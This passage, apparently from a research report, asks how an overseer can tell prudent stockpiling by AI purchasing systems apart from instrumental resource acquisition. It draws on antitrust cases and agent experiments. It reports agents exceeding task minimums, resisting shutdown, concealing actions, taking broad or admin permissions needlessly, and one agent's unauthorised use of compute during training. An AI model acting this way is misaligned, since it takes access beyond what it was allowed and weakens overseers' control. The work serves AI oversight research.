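A system can build up a surplus of task-specific parts for reasons other than prudence. Under the fungibility criterion, surplus gearboxes are more reassuring than surplus cash because the system can do less with them. But buying them can also keep other companies from getting what they need, which may give the buyer influence far beyond one model of machine. A system may also overstock parts because its score treats them as free.

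### How narrow parts can give wide influence

An order for parts that rivals can't use can still hurt a rival by taking up the supplier's capacity. The packaging-machine maker's gearboxes fit only one model and are nearly worthless to anyone else. Suppose the supplier can make up to 150 gearboxes a quarter to any customer's design, and a rival needs 60 in its own design. If the system orders 80, the supplier can make all 60 for the rival. If it orders 120, the extra 40 leave the supplier with room for only 30 of them, and the rival has no gearboxes for 30 of its machines.

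Suppose the company is certain to need exactly 80 gearboxes, so the extra ones don't protect it from a shortage. As before, it loses $1,000 on each unused gearbox and earns $10,000 on each additional machine it sells. If ten of the rival's disappointed customers come to the company, it earns $100,000 from them and loses $30,000 on the 30 gearboxes it still can't use. Even four such customers would make the purchase profitable.

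Salop and Scheffman (1983) named this kind of strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They later summarised models in which a dominant firm profits by buying up a scarce input, even at a premium, to keep rivals out. Such a firm might also refuse to sell the input to potential rivals at any price. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987) they compare this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive others out of business. Raising a rival's costs can work even if the rival stays in the market, and it does not necessarily require classical market power, so a medium-sized manufacturer could do it too.

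*Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* criticises this literature as a set of elaborate models of what firms might do. The gearbox example has the same weakness, since it assumes that the rival has no other supplier. If another workshop can make the rival's gearboxes at about the same price, the company has wasted $40,000 and gained no influence. An overseer who suspects this strategy should first find out which other suppliers the other buyers could use.

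American courts have had to decide when buying too much of an input is unlawful. By 2001 the timber company Weyerhaeuser was buying about 65% of the alder logs for sale in its part of the Pacific Northwest, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co., Inc*. A rival sawmill, Ross-Simmons, sued, and the central question at trial was whether Weyerhaeuser had bought more logs than it needed, or paid more than necessary, to keep the rival from getting logs at a fair price. This resembles the idea of an excess holding, except that the buyer's purpose also matters.

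The jury found against Weyerhaeuser, but the Supreme Court's *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber* (2007) set a stricter test. In predatory bidding, as the Court described it, a buyer first bids up the price of an input until rival buyers cannot survive, then uses its monopsony power (market power on the buying side) to push the price down and recover its losses. According to LexPlug's *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co. Case Brief*, a plaintiff must prove that the bidding raised the cost of the finished product above the revenue from selling it, and that there is a dangerous probability that the buyer will recover its losses through monopsony power. Ross-Simmons had conceded that it could not meet the equivalent standard for predatory pricing, so the verdict could not stand.

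Weyerhaeuser had a possible innocent explanation, since it had invested more than $75 million in its mills in the region between 1990 and 2000, and bigger mills need more logs. An overseer needs much less evidence to ask questions than a court needs to award damages, but the Court's two requirements are still useful. Hedging does not explain a purchase that loses money on the assigned task and pays off only if someone else loses access.

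The gearbox example does not quite match what the Court described, because the company gains by selling more machines rather than by paying less for gearboxes. Salop (2005), in *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers*, treats the two strategies separately. In slides that the Department of Justice published as *Steven C. Salop Presentation*, he argues that where overbuying raises rivals' costs, the standard should be more interventionist and should not require proof that the buyer sold its product below cost.

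Salop is most concerned about companies that warehouse inputs or engage in "naked" overbuying, buying an input solely to deny it to rivals and then discarding it. He notes that a company usually uses the extra input to make more of its product. An overseer should therefore check whether the factory uses the surplus parts. Parts left unused while other buyers face shortages deserve more attention than they would get under the criterion.

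A buyer may not need any stock to gain this influence. In 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly signed contracts in which electric utilities agreed not to supply power to its rivals. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, Alcoa bought no electricity from these utilities and was paying for the ability to raise aluminium prices. Alcoa's inventory would not have shown this arrangement.

### What a buyer can make its suppliers do

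A company's leverage over a supplier depends on which side would lose more if they stopped dealing with each other. The packaging-machine maker buys 120 gearboxes a quarter, which is 80% of its supplier's capacity, so the supplier would lose most of its income if the company left. The company cannot build its machines without gearboxes, but with 40 spares and sales of 80 machines a quarter, it can last about six and a half weeks without a delivery. If the supplier would run out of money in four weeks, it will probably give way first. The same 40 gearboxes protect the assembly line and strengthen the company's bargaining position, so the composition of the stockpile cannot show which purpose the system had.

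Four common arrangements combine protection and influence in different proportions:

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it lets the buyer dictate |
|---|---|---|
| Dual sourcing | The failure of one supplier | Price, if the threat to move orders is credible |
| Volume commitment | A lack of capacity when orders rise | Part of the supplier's schedule, and so what is left for others |
| Prepayment | A supplier without the money to produce, or a low place in the queue | Delivery priority, and sometimes what the supplier invests in |
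| Exclusivity | Other buyers taking the supply | Whom the supplier may serve |

Dual sourcing fits prudent hedging best. It protects the buyer, as alternative suppliers protected Nokia after the Albuquerque fire, and leaves other companies free to buy from both suppliers. It also makes each supplier less dependent on the buyer, so a system trying to control its suppliers would have reason to avoid it unless it could become the main customer of both.

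Volume commitments bind the buyer as well as the supplier. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes a common contract in which the buyer sends its first forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it may change the forecast by up to 30%, and four weeks after that by up to 15%, when the forecast becomes a binding order. A first forecast of 100 gearboxes can therefore end as an order for anything from about 60 to 149. If the company ends up needing only 40, it still has to take 60. An overseer who hasn't read the contract might blame the purchasing system for the 20 surplus gearboxes.

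A buyer that prepays has most of its influence over the supplier before it pays. A supplier that needs $500,000 for new machinery may promise a great deal to get it, but once the supplier has the money, the buyer depends on it to deliver. A system seeking lasting control would pay in stages, but so would a careful human buyer, to limit the company's loss if the supplier fails.

Exclusivity is the hardest of the four to explain as protection. If the supplier can make 150 gearboxes and the company could need at most 120, reserving 120 fully protects the company. An exclusive contract would also stop anyone else from buying the other 30, without protecting the company any further. Exclusivity may still have an ordinary commercial purpose, such as keeping a design secret, so the overseer should ask what it is for.

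Leverage over one supplier may be quite specific. A gearbox workshop can offer faster delivery, different gearboxes or more of them, but it cannot provide servers or trucks. If the system has similar leverage over a steel mill, a freight company, a cloud provider and a contract manufacturer, it can get goods made and moved, and computations run. Together, these narrow relationships would help with a wide range of goals, including ones outside the factory.

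Leverage over a single supplier can still be general if the supplier's concessions come as money. A $50 discount on each of 480 gearboxes a year saves $24,000, which is as useful to the system as any other cash if it is allowed to spend the savings. Leverage over one supplier is also general if many businesses depend on that supplier, as they do on an electric utility. The number of suppliers is therefore only a first indication of how general the leverage is, and an overseer also has to ask what each supplier could provide and who else needs it.

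Who can use the leverage also matters. The company owns the contracts and keeps them if it replaces the purchasing system. But if a supplier follows the system's instructions without asking a person to approve them, the system controls that supplier in practice while this continues.

### Overstocking without any wider aim

Many companies track service level, the share of demand they fill from stock or the share of periods without a shortage. A purchasing system scored only on service level is not penalized for leftovers, so Co, the cost of a leftover in the newsvendor rule, is zero.

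In the earlier calculation, expected demand was 80 gearboxes with a standard deviation of 30, and a missing gearbox cost $10,000. If only the charge for a leftover changes, the rule gives:

| Charge for a leftover gearbox | Target probability of meeting all demand | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90.9% | 120 |
| $100 | 99.0% | 150 |
| $10 | 99.9% | 173 |
| $1 | 99.99% | 192 |
| $0 | 100% | No upper limit |

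With no charge, the system always gains a little from another gearbox, because a normal distribution leaves some chance of higher demand. It stops only when it runs out of money or shelf space. A spending cap limits the damage, as a fixed budget did for language models in the Beer Game, but a system with this score would still tend to buy up to the cap.

The company's actual expected loss from leftovers and shortages combined is about $54,000 a quarter at 120 gearboxes and about $112,000 at 192, where nearly all of it comes from leftovers. The system has roughly doubled the expected loss to remove a small remaining risk, yet under the criterion, the surplus would count as a sign of prudence.

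An overseer can test this explanation by adding the missing charge to the score. If the stock then falls from 192 to about 120, as the rule predicts, the score was probably at fault. The size of the fall matters because an acquisitive system would also buy fewer gearboxes in response to the charge. If the stock falls only to 160, the overseer still has to explain the 40 gearboxes above the predicted level.

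A system with this score should overstock ordinary bolts as readily as custom castings, after adjusting for how much demand for each varies. A system seeking leverage should concentrate on parts with few suppliers, because it gains nothing from hoarding bolts that a hundred firms sell. Sanz found that ordinary manufacturers also hold more inputs when suppliers are scarce. A surplus of bolts is therefore fairly clear evidence of a bad score, while a surplus of castings could also come from hedging or seeking leverage.

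The result may be harmful even if the score fully explains the system's behavior. If the score also ignores the cost of contracts, the system will collect exclusive rights and capacity reservations as well as gearboxes, because each makes a shortage slightly less likely. It could end up controlling much of a scarce supply without ever having an aim beyond the factory.

An AI system with a narrow final goal can also stockpile specific parts. Suppose the operators tell a system to keep model A in production for as long as possible, and the system expects the only gearbox supplier to close within a year. Since it will soon be impossible to buy the part, the system may order enough gearboxes for the next twenty years, even if customers are losing interest in the machine. Nobody asked for twenty years of protection, but this is not convergent acquisition, because the gearboxes help with hardly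 any other goal. An AI system that knew about the criterion could also shift its holdings towards specific parts.

### Ordering more because supply is short

A buyer who needs 80 gearboxes and expects the supplier to fill only half of each order has a reason to order 160. Suppose two companies each need 80, but the supplier can make only 80 in total and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 80, each gets 40. If one doubles its order, it gets 53 and the other gets 27. If both double, each gets 40 again. When the supplier recovers and fills both orders, each company has 80 gearboxes it doesn't need.

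Lee and colleagues call this the rationing game. In their model, several identical retailers place orders before they know demand or the manufacturer's output. If output falls short of the total ordered, the manufacturer divides it in proportion to the orders. At equilibrium, when no retailer can do better by changing its own order, each orders at least the newsvendor quantity. If demand and output can vary continuously, each orders strictly more.

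A simplified version with two buyers shows how much the penalty for leftovers matters. Each needs exactly 80 gearboxes and loses $10,000 for every one it lacks. There is a 25% chance that the supplier makes only 80 in total, and otherwise it fills every order. If both buyers order z, one more gearbox on a buyer's order brings it about 20 ÷ z extra gearboxes in a shortage, so the expected gain is 50,000 ÷ z dollars. If there is no shortage, the extra gearbox goes unused at a cost of c, so the expected loss is 0.75c. The gain and loss are equal when

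z = 50,000 ÷ 0.75c

If the formula gives less than 80, the buyers order only what they need. At a cost of $1,000 per unused gearbox, it gives 67, so each buyer orders 80. At $500 each orders 133, and at $100 each orders 667. A score that undercounts the cost of unused gearboxes can therefore lead an honest buyer to order far more than it needs, even though each buyer still gets only 40 gearboxes in a shortage.

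*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee et al., 1997) reports that the computer industry perceived shortages of DRAM, a common type of memory chip, several times in the 1980s. Orders rose sharply, although consumption did not. Customers placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. An overseer who counted only the chips in stock would have missed these orders, but counting every open order as a future holding would have overestimated the surplus.

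Buyers who over-order because they fear a shortage sometimes do receive the goods. Motorola could not make enough phones for the Christmas seasons of 1992 and 1993, so distributors who feared another shortage ordered far too many near the end of 1994. Motorola announced record fourth-quarter earnings in January 1995, but its share price fell by almost 10% when investors realised that dealers were overstocked. The distributors had a defensive motive, to protect their own sales, but their orders misled Motorola.

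*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* provides more systematic evidence, covering 3,251 products over 1,370 days at 73 stores with a single supplier. When the supplier ran short, stores rushed to build up their own stocks before the expected shortage reached them. This stockpiling added 6% to 19% to the study's measures of the bullwhip effect, the tendency of orders to vary more than sales.

Shortage gaming takes supply from other buyers, just as a deliberate attempt to raise their costs would, so harm to rivals is not enough to show that a system was acquiring parts to gain influence. The supplier's allocation rule is a better clue. General Motors allocated scarce cars to dealers according to their past sales, so a larger order did not bring a larger share. If a purchasing system has information that its supplier allocates this way and still doubles its order, shortage gaming doesn't explain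 the increase, and the overseer should look for another reason.

A system may also stock up because parts are temporarily cheap. Lee and colleagues prove that a buyer whose supplier alternates between a low and a high price should aim for a higher stock level when the price is low. In their example, a retailer restocks to 100 units at the low price but only to 30 at the high one. Delivery costs have a similar effect, since a full truckload costs less per unit to ship but may contain a month's supply. Before treating a large stock as a hedge or a fault, an overseer should check the prices and freight terms on the day the system bought it.

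A rise in demand can also produce an order that looks like panic buying. Suppose each week's demand depends partly on the week before, with a correlation of 0.5, and orders take three weeks to arrive. In Lee and colleagues' model, if demand rises from 80 to 100, the best order is about 119. The buyer replaces the 100 it sold and adds 19 because it now expects higher demand. If sales then fall unexpectedly, the buyer has a surplus even though its forecast was reasonable.

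### A hoarding law based on quantity, purpose and scarcity

American law has a different test for hoarding. Section 102 of the Defense Production Act, codified as *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*, forbids anyone to accumulate certain materials "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption" or for resale above prevailing market prices. The ban covers materials that the President has designated as scarce, or whose supply the accumulation would threaten, and the President must publish every designation. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

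In March 2020, President Trump delegated the Defense Production Act's power to prevent hoarding of health and medical supplies needed against COVID-19. President Biden revoked that order in April 2024. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A stopgap funding bill to December 11 covered the Act, according to a trade group's summary, ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

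Whether a stockpile violates Section 102 does not depend on how many uses the material has. Applying the limit on quantity requires an estimate of reasonable demand, which is as difficult as any estimate of an excess holding. A buyer who stays within the limit can still break the law by planning to resell at inflated prices. Far exceeding the limit may be legal if the material is plentiful. A 1951 amendment also lets the President set conditions and exceptions so that companies can keep substantial inventories in certain cases.

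An overseer could copy this approach by asking how much the factory reasonably needs, what the system plans to do with the rest, and whether other buyers are unable to get enough. The 40 gearboxes would be acceptable if customers might order 120 machines, but would need investigation if demand were certain to be 80 and the supplier were turning other customers away. Section 102 concerns materials, so it would probably not apply to the $2 million of extra cash.

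## What have AI agents been seen to accumulate?

Researchers have watched AI agents build up surpluses in simulated businesses and on test computers. In the simulated businesses, most of the clearly unneeded holdings were ordinary inventory. The evidence on general-purpose resources comes mainly from other experiments, in which agents administered computers or chose software tools and had no parts to buy.

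### Unsold goods and growing cash balances

The agent in *AutoVend* starts with 40,000 yuan and 20 empty vending machines, which it runs for 180 simulated days. It can order any of 1,372 products, and deliveries take about three days. Sending someone to a machine costs 35 yuan a day, and storing a unit in the warehouse costs 0.03 yuan a day. Goods expire 30 or 90 days after they arrive. Five models each ran the business three times. For comparison, a simple program set its stock levels with the newsvendor rule and refilled the machines weekly.

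| Manager | Average final cash and stock, thousand yuan | Goods wasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% |

All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program. It did so in all three of its runs.

In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some of those products were running low, but others had sold nothing in that time. The warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units of one unsold product when the agent ordered another 80.

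The repeated order suggests that the agent copied an old list without checking which items had sold. The fungibility criterion would count this as hedging, because the agent could do nothing with the goods except sell them from its machines. But the 20 machines hold 4,000 units in total, and this one product could have filled more than half of that space, which no plausible rise in demand would justify. Acquisition doesn't explain the order either, since the stock gave the agent no leverage over anyone. *AutoVend* presents the case as an illustration and makes no claim about how common such errors are or what causes them.

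The scoring barely penalized this mistake. Final net assets are cash plus unexpired stock, valued at cost. Units ordered on day 169 would arrive around day 172 and could not expire before the run ended on day 180, so they would still count at their full purchase price. The agent would lose only about 20 yuan in storage charges. The surplus would not appear in the waste figures either, because they include only goods that expired or that the agent threw away.

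An agent can also have a large total stock but too little of the products it needs. In another Kimi K3 run, the agent saw 4,701 units in the warehouse and tried to restock machines at seven sites. The simulator rejected all 49 transfers because there was too little of each product the agent had asked for.

Errors can leave an agent with too much cash as well. On an average day, a quarter of Claude Sonnet 5.5's machines were empty, often while the warehouse held products that belonged in them. The agent earned about 350 yuan a day after costs, and its daily gross profit was 5.9% of the value of its stock. Depending on how many visits it paid for, this implies an average stock worth between about 7,000 and 21,000 yuan, so most of its final 103,000 yuan was probably cash. An agent that wanted money should have loaded the machines, because it had already paid for the goods, but a controller who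 saw cash piling up while machines stood empty might well suspect it of putting money ahead of its task.

We can infer almost nothing about the agent's motive from the growth of its cash in *AutoVend*. The agent is instructed to maximise net assets and told that only selling goods above cost increases them. An agent that simply follows these instructions will accumulate cash, and so will one that wants money for some other purpose.

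Holding cash also does not protect the agent in this simulation, because its balance can fall below zero without incurring interest or ending the run. The agent also cannot spend cash on anything outside the business. The simulation therefore lacks both the usual reason to keep a prudent reserve and the opportunities that would make cash attractive to an acquisitive agent.

In Backlund and Petersson's earlier vending simulation, holding cash protected agents slightly, since a run ended if the agent could not pay a $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. The agents started with $500, enough for 250 days of fees. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more cash than it started with, and it was not the run with the highest net worth. Backlund and Petersson note that the simulation also tests the ability to acquire capital, which AI systems would need in many hypothetical dangerous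 scenarios. But the agents' job was to make money, so their success is evidence of ability, not of an inclination to gather money nobody asked for. Most of the models tested came out in 2024, and newer ones are much more capable.

### Stockpiles from faulty rules and unstable ordering

*The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2026) describes a stockpile that grew because a replenishment procedure was missing a step. The paper simulates 150 days of a supply chain in which a single product passes from a supplier to a manufacturer and then to a retailer. In the first collaborative version, the manufacturer ordered on behalf of the retailer, which stopped placing its own orders. But the procedure had no step for sending the goods on to the retailer. The manufacturer's stock rose sharply while the retailer ran out, and early versions of the system often met less than 5% of customer demand.

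Dhar calls this hoarding but attributes it to the operating procedure rather than to strategic intent by the AI. The final version sent stock to the retailer automatically and used stock targets set by the AI. It met all demand under each of three responses to a transport disruption.

The experiment is weak evidence about language models. In the final test, ordinary code replaced the model's text generation to make the results repeatable. Even the version with no AI met only about 11% of demand, although disruptions lasted at most 20 days, which suggests that the simulation was poorly tuned. Still, the experiment clearly shows a warehouse filling up with one product when nobody had planned a reserve. An overseer who considered only hedging and acquisition as explanations would have misdiagnosed the stockpile.

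Language models have also become much better on average at the four-firm Beer Game. Long and colleagues compared recent models with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. With no special help, Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower than the student teams. Its costs still varied from game to game, averaging 1,585 but reaching 2,847 in the worst game. GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927, and its worst game cost 8,644.

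To see where this variation came from, Long and colleagues ran the game 30 times with the same model, instructions and customer demand. The retailer's orders varied only slightly between runs, but the factory's varied widely, and the differences grew over time as early orders changed later stock levels. Taking the most common of 10 or 100 sampled answers didn't help, though it should have if the cause were random variation in the model's answers. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and make systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring goods already on the way.

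An overseer of a real company sees only one history. If the same system facing the same demand can end up with very different stocks, a surplus in that one history is weak evidence of a lasting aim. Rerunning the system in a simulator would help, since a surplus that appears in only a few runs is probably an accident. A surplus that appears in nearly every run could come from a lasting aim or from a mistake the system makes every time.

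In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) made customer demand equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8 in each period, and the agents knew that this would not change. High demand in one period was therefore no reason to expect high demand in the next, which removed one legitimate reason for large orders. The order variance of DeepSeek and GPT agents still rose by 74% to 82% along the chain. Shortage gaming cannot explain this because no supplier had to divide its goods among several customers. When the agents could also see stocks and unfilled orders at other stages, order variance fell for every model configuration they tested. At least some of the excess ordering therefore came from poor use of limited information.

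Other surpluses may follow from ordinary decision biases. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested whether language models cling to average demand when they should order more or less than that. They describe such an agent's order as

order = average demand + a × (best order − average demand)

An agent with a = 1 orders the best quantity, and one with a = 0 orders the average. Most of the five models tested showed some human-like bias, although GPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model largely avoided it in the newsvendor problem.

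This bias can make an agent overstock the wrong parts. Suppose average demand for a part is 80, with a standard deviation of 30, and leftovers are costly enough that the newsvendor rule sets the chance of meeting all demand at 30%. The best order is then about 64, but an agent with a = 0.5 orders 72. For another part with the same average demand, shortages cost much more than leftovers and the best order is 120, but the same agent orders only 100. The agent therefore holds too many of the part with costly leftovers and too few of the part with costly shortages. Leftovers are often costly because nobody else wants them, so the surplus may consist of highly specific parts. The criterion would count that surplus as hedging, although a prudent planner would have held fewer of those parts and more of the others.

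These games each have only one product, so they cannot test whether the composition of a surplus reveals its purpose. Long and colleagues gave some agents a budget, but it only capped their orders, and agents could not build it up for other uses. In one network that Zhao and colleagues included, agents could pay more for a faster supplier, but they could not choose between a specialized part and a general-purpose asset.

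### Computing resources beyond the task

Unlike the business simulations, Azarm and colleagues' test of AI system administrators had a minimum for each task. Seven models each worked through sequences of ten tasks on a Linux computer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven, judged whether the models had gone beyond those minimums.

The judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of the 2,800 tasks, a raw rate of 1.82%. Human reviewers examined all 51 and considered 11 benign, which leaves 40 cases, or 1.43%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, at 5.56%.

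The correction mostly deals with false alarms. To look for missed cases, the reviewers checked a random sample of 51 tasks that the judge had not flagged, and then some more. They found no mistakes and assumed the judge was right about all 2,749 unflagged tasks. If it had missed 1% of them, there would be about 27 more cases, and the first 51 checks would probably have found none.

These totals also include behaviour that has little to do with stockpiles, such as resisting shutdown and concealing actions. The judge scored resource acquisition separately, and those scores appear below next to scores for changing the environment beyond what the task required. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over all of a model's tasks.

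| Model | Resource acquisition | Changing the environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.008 | 0.035 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | 0.075 |
| Grok 4 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

Azarm and colleagues report an average of 0.87% for resource acquisition across seven models. GPT-5 mini accounts for about 60% of that, and the other six models average about 0.4%. The human corrections do not apply to these figures, and the figures are not the share of tasks in which an agent hoarded something. GPT-5 mini's resource acquisition score is several times its overall power-seeking rate of 0.8%, so the two measures can't be on the same scale. The category also covers unnecessary data collection and network exploration, which have no obvious counterpart in a warehouse.

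The judge assigned each behaviour to only one category, which may have lowered the resource scores. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished its task, invented a data-processing job, and installed two programs to carry it out. The judge recorded this as a change to the environment and scored it zero for resource acquisition. An auditor interested in stockpiles might have classified it as resource acquisition.

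Gemini 2.5 Pro's high overall rate probably reflects confusion in many cases. It could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them before receiving instructions, guessing what they required. Azarm and colleagues consider some of this hallucination rather than strategy. As with Kimi K3's repeated orders, the agent did more than the task needed because it misunderstood the task.

Agents were also more likely to exceed the minimum when they were struggling. The judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The pattern remained after Azarm and colleagues allowed for differences between tasks. It resembles the earlier finding that agents took more forbidden shortcuts when the permitted route was blocked. In both cases, an agent may seek extra resources to finish its task.

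Outside these tests, the developers of ROME, a language-model agent, reported unauthorised use of computing capacity during its training. This might reflect a learned tendency to acquire resources, but it might also come from random exploration, a poorly designed reward, imitation of training data or a security fault.

### Broad tools when a narrow one would do

A tool that can read only one calendar is like a custom part, while one that can read a user's calendar, email and files is more like a general-purpose asset. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a choice between three tools with narrow permissions and three with broader ones in each of 544 simulated scenarios. Two AI judges checked that every tool could complete the task by itself, and human reviewers then removed doubtful cases. Without these checks, an agent might have chosen a broad tool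 because no narrow one would work.

Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the narrow ones. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

These rates are less alarming compared with chance. An agent choosing at random among the six tools would start with a broad tool half the time. If every narrow tool failed and the agent never tried the same tool twice, it would use a broad tool too early in 95% of scenarios. A rate of 30% therefore means a model does not reliably avoid unnecessary permissions, but it is not evidence that the model prefers them. Even Qwen3-8B's rate could come from an agent that chooses tools without considering permissions.

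The narrow tools sometimes failed temporarily, for example with a connection error, and these failures strongly affected which tools agents chose. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that failures make agents doubt whether the narrow tools can do the job.

That doubt may be reasonable. If an agent starts out 90% confident that the narrow tools can do the job, and capable tools still fail temporarily half the time, its confidence should fall to about 69% after two failures. The experimenters know that a third narrow tool would suffice, but the agent doesn't. An overseer and a purchasing system can likewise disagree about a safety stock because one of them knows something about a supplier that the other doesn't.

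Most models were especially likely to pick tools that had administrator rights or bypassed safety checks, and least likely to pick tools that affected more users or systems than necessary. An agent trying to extend its influence would have reason to favour tools with wider reach, so these choices look more like attempts to remove obstacles to the current task. This evidence is not conclusive, because administrator rights are also useful for many other purposes.

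Agents' unnecessary use of broad tools seems to be separate from a willingness to cause harm. When Yang and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 42% to 7%, but its unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50% to 61%. Training aimed directly at choosing narrower tools reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use from 65% to 27%.

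Convenience is another possible explanation. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. The narrow tools usually required details such as a particular folder or account, while the broader ones needed fewer inputs. The models were not shown the privilege levels or told to use the least access possible. They chose more access than necessary in 44% to 61% of the 1,543 tool-choice tasks. When a broad option looked faster or simpler than a series of narrow steps, that rate reached 92%.

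*FORTIS* scores strictly, counting any tool outside the reference set as excessive, even one with narrow permissions. The results also can't distinguish seeking access from saving effort. A purchasing system might likewise sign one large framework contract because that takes less work than placing twenty small orders, and gain leverage over the supplier without having sought it.

Both sets of experiments record which tool an agent uses for its current task. They do not test whether the agent would give something up to keep broad access after the task ends, which would be closer to holding surplus cash or reserving capacity for later.

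### What can each design show about the criterion?

None of these designs meets all the requirements for a direct test of the criterion, but each provides part of the evidence:

| Design | Choice between specific and general resources | Estimate of need | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending simulations | Stock or cash, but cash has few other uses | Partial, from sales records and a rule-based program | Errors can produce either kind of surplus | Whether cash growth has a purpose beyond the score |
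| One-product supply chains | None | Fairly good when demand is known | Errors often produce surplus stock | Anything about composition |
| Linux administration | No matched specific resource | A minimum for each task, which is open to dispute | How often agents exceed that minimum | Whether they prefer general resources to specific ones |
| Tool-choice benchmarks | Narrow or broad permissions | Checked in advance | Whether agents economise on access | Whether they would build a reserve of it |

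The vending results count against the strong form of the criterion, because they include a specific surplus that was not prudent and a probable cash surplus that did not require a wider aim. The weak form is harder to assess, because these experiments contain almost no agents known to be acquisitive.

The main exception is a check that Azarm and colleagues ran on their judge. They explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and expand its operations beyond its assigned tasks, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. But that agent had been told to seek power and had no gearboxes to buy, so we still don't know what an acquisitive purchasing system would stock.

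## How much should a general-purpose surplus change an overseer's mind?

An overseer who applies the fungibility criterion and finds a general-purpose surplus needs to know how often prudent systems build one and how common acquisitive systems are. Similarly, a doctor with a positive test result needs to know how often healthy people test positive and how common the disease is.

The prior is the probability of acquisition before the overseer sees the surplus, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the surplus is under acquisition than under hedging, connects them:

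posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 purchasing systems are acquisitive and the rest are prudent, so the prior is 1%. A general-purpose surplus appears in 80% of the acquisitive systems and 20% of the prudent ones. (All these figures are invented.) The overseer will then find a surplus in 80 acquisitive systems and 1,980 prudent ones, so the posterior is 80 ÷ 2,060, or about 3.9%. In odds, a likelihood ratio of 4 turns 1 to 99 into 4 to 99. Finding a surplus nearly quadruples the probability that a system is acquisitive, but about 96% of the systems with a surplus are prudent.

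The 20% depends on the factory. Where risk pooling justifies flexible reserves, more prudent systems will show a surplus if the overseer estimates need one product at a time:

| Prudent systems with a general-purpose surplus | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 13.9% |
| 10% | 8 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 4 | 3.9% |
| 40% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 1 | 1.0% |

In the last row, the surplus is no evidence of instrumental resource acquisition. An overseer can make a surplus informative again by using a model of need that allows for pooling, because a justified shared reserve then no longer counts as excess.

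Nobody knows the right prior for purchasing systems. Benchmarks count forbidden or excessive actions per task, not the share of systems with wider aims. Their results suggest that the prior should depend on both the model and the situation. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the forbidden shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded, taking them in 17% of their samples, against about 2% for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of the cases. The same surplus would raise a 10% prior probability of acquisition to 31%, but a 0.1% prior to only 0.4%.

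A posterior of 3.9% may still justify an audit. If an audit costs $2,000 and catching an acquisitive system saves $100,000, the audit is worth its cost once the probability of acquisition exceeds 2%. The surplus raises the overseer's estimate above that threshold. If freezing the account would cost $50,000 in lost production, the probability would have to exceed 50% to justify it.

### Error takes most of the probability

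The calculation so far assumes that every system is either prudent or acquisitive. Suppose instead that 10% of systems have a faulty forecast or a misspecified objective, 1% are acquisitive and 89% are prudent. Error can produce either kind of surplus, so the invented figures below give it a fairly high chance of producing both:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a general-purpose surplus | Posterior after seeing one | Chance of a parts surplus | Posterior after seeing one |
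|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 1% | 80% | 3.4% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Error | 10% | 50% | 21.2% | 60% | 14.4% |
| Prudence | 89% | 20% | 75.4% | 40% | 85.2% |

After a general-purpose surplus, error is about six times as probable as acquisition, so an overseer should check the forecast and the scoring formula before looking for hidden aims. A parts surplus makes acquisition less probable, as the criterion implies, but makes error more probable, so it is a poor reason to stop checking.

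### Why behaviour does not reveal a unique goal

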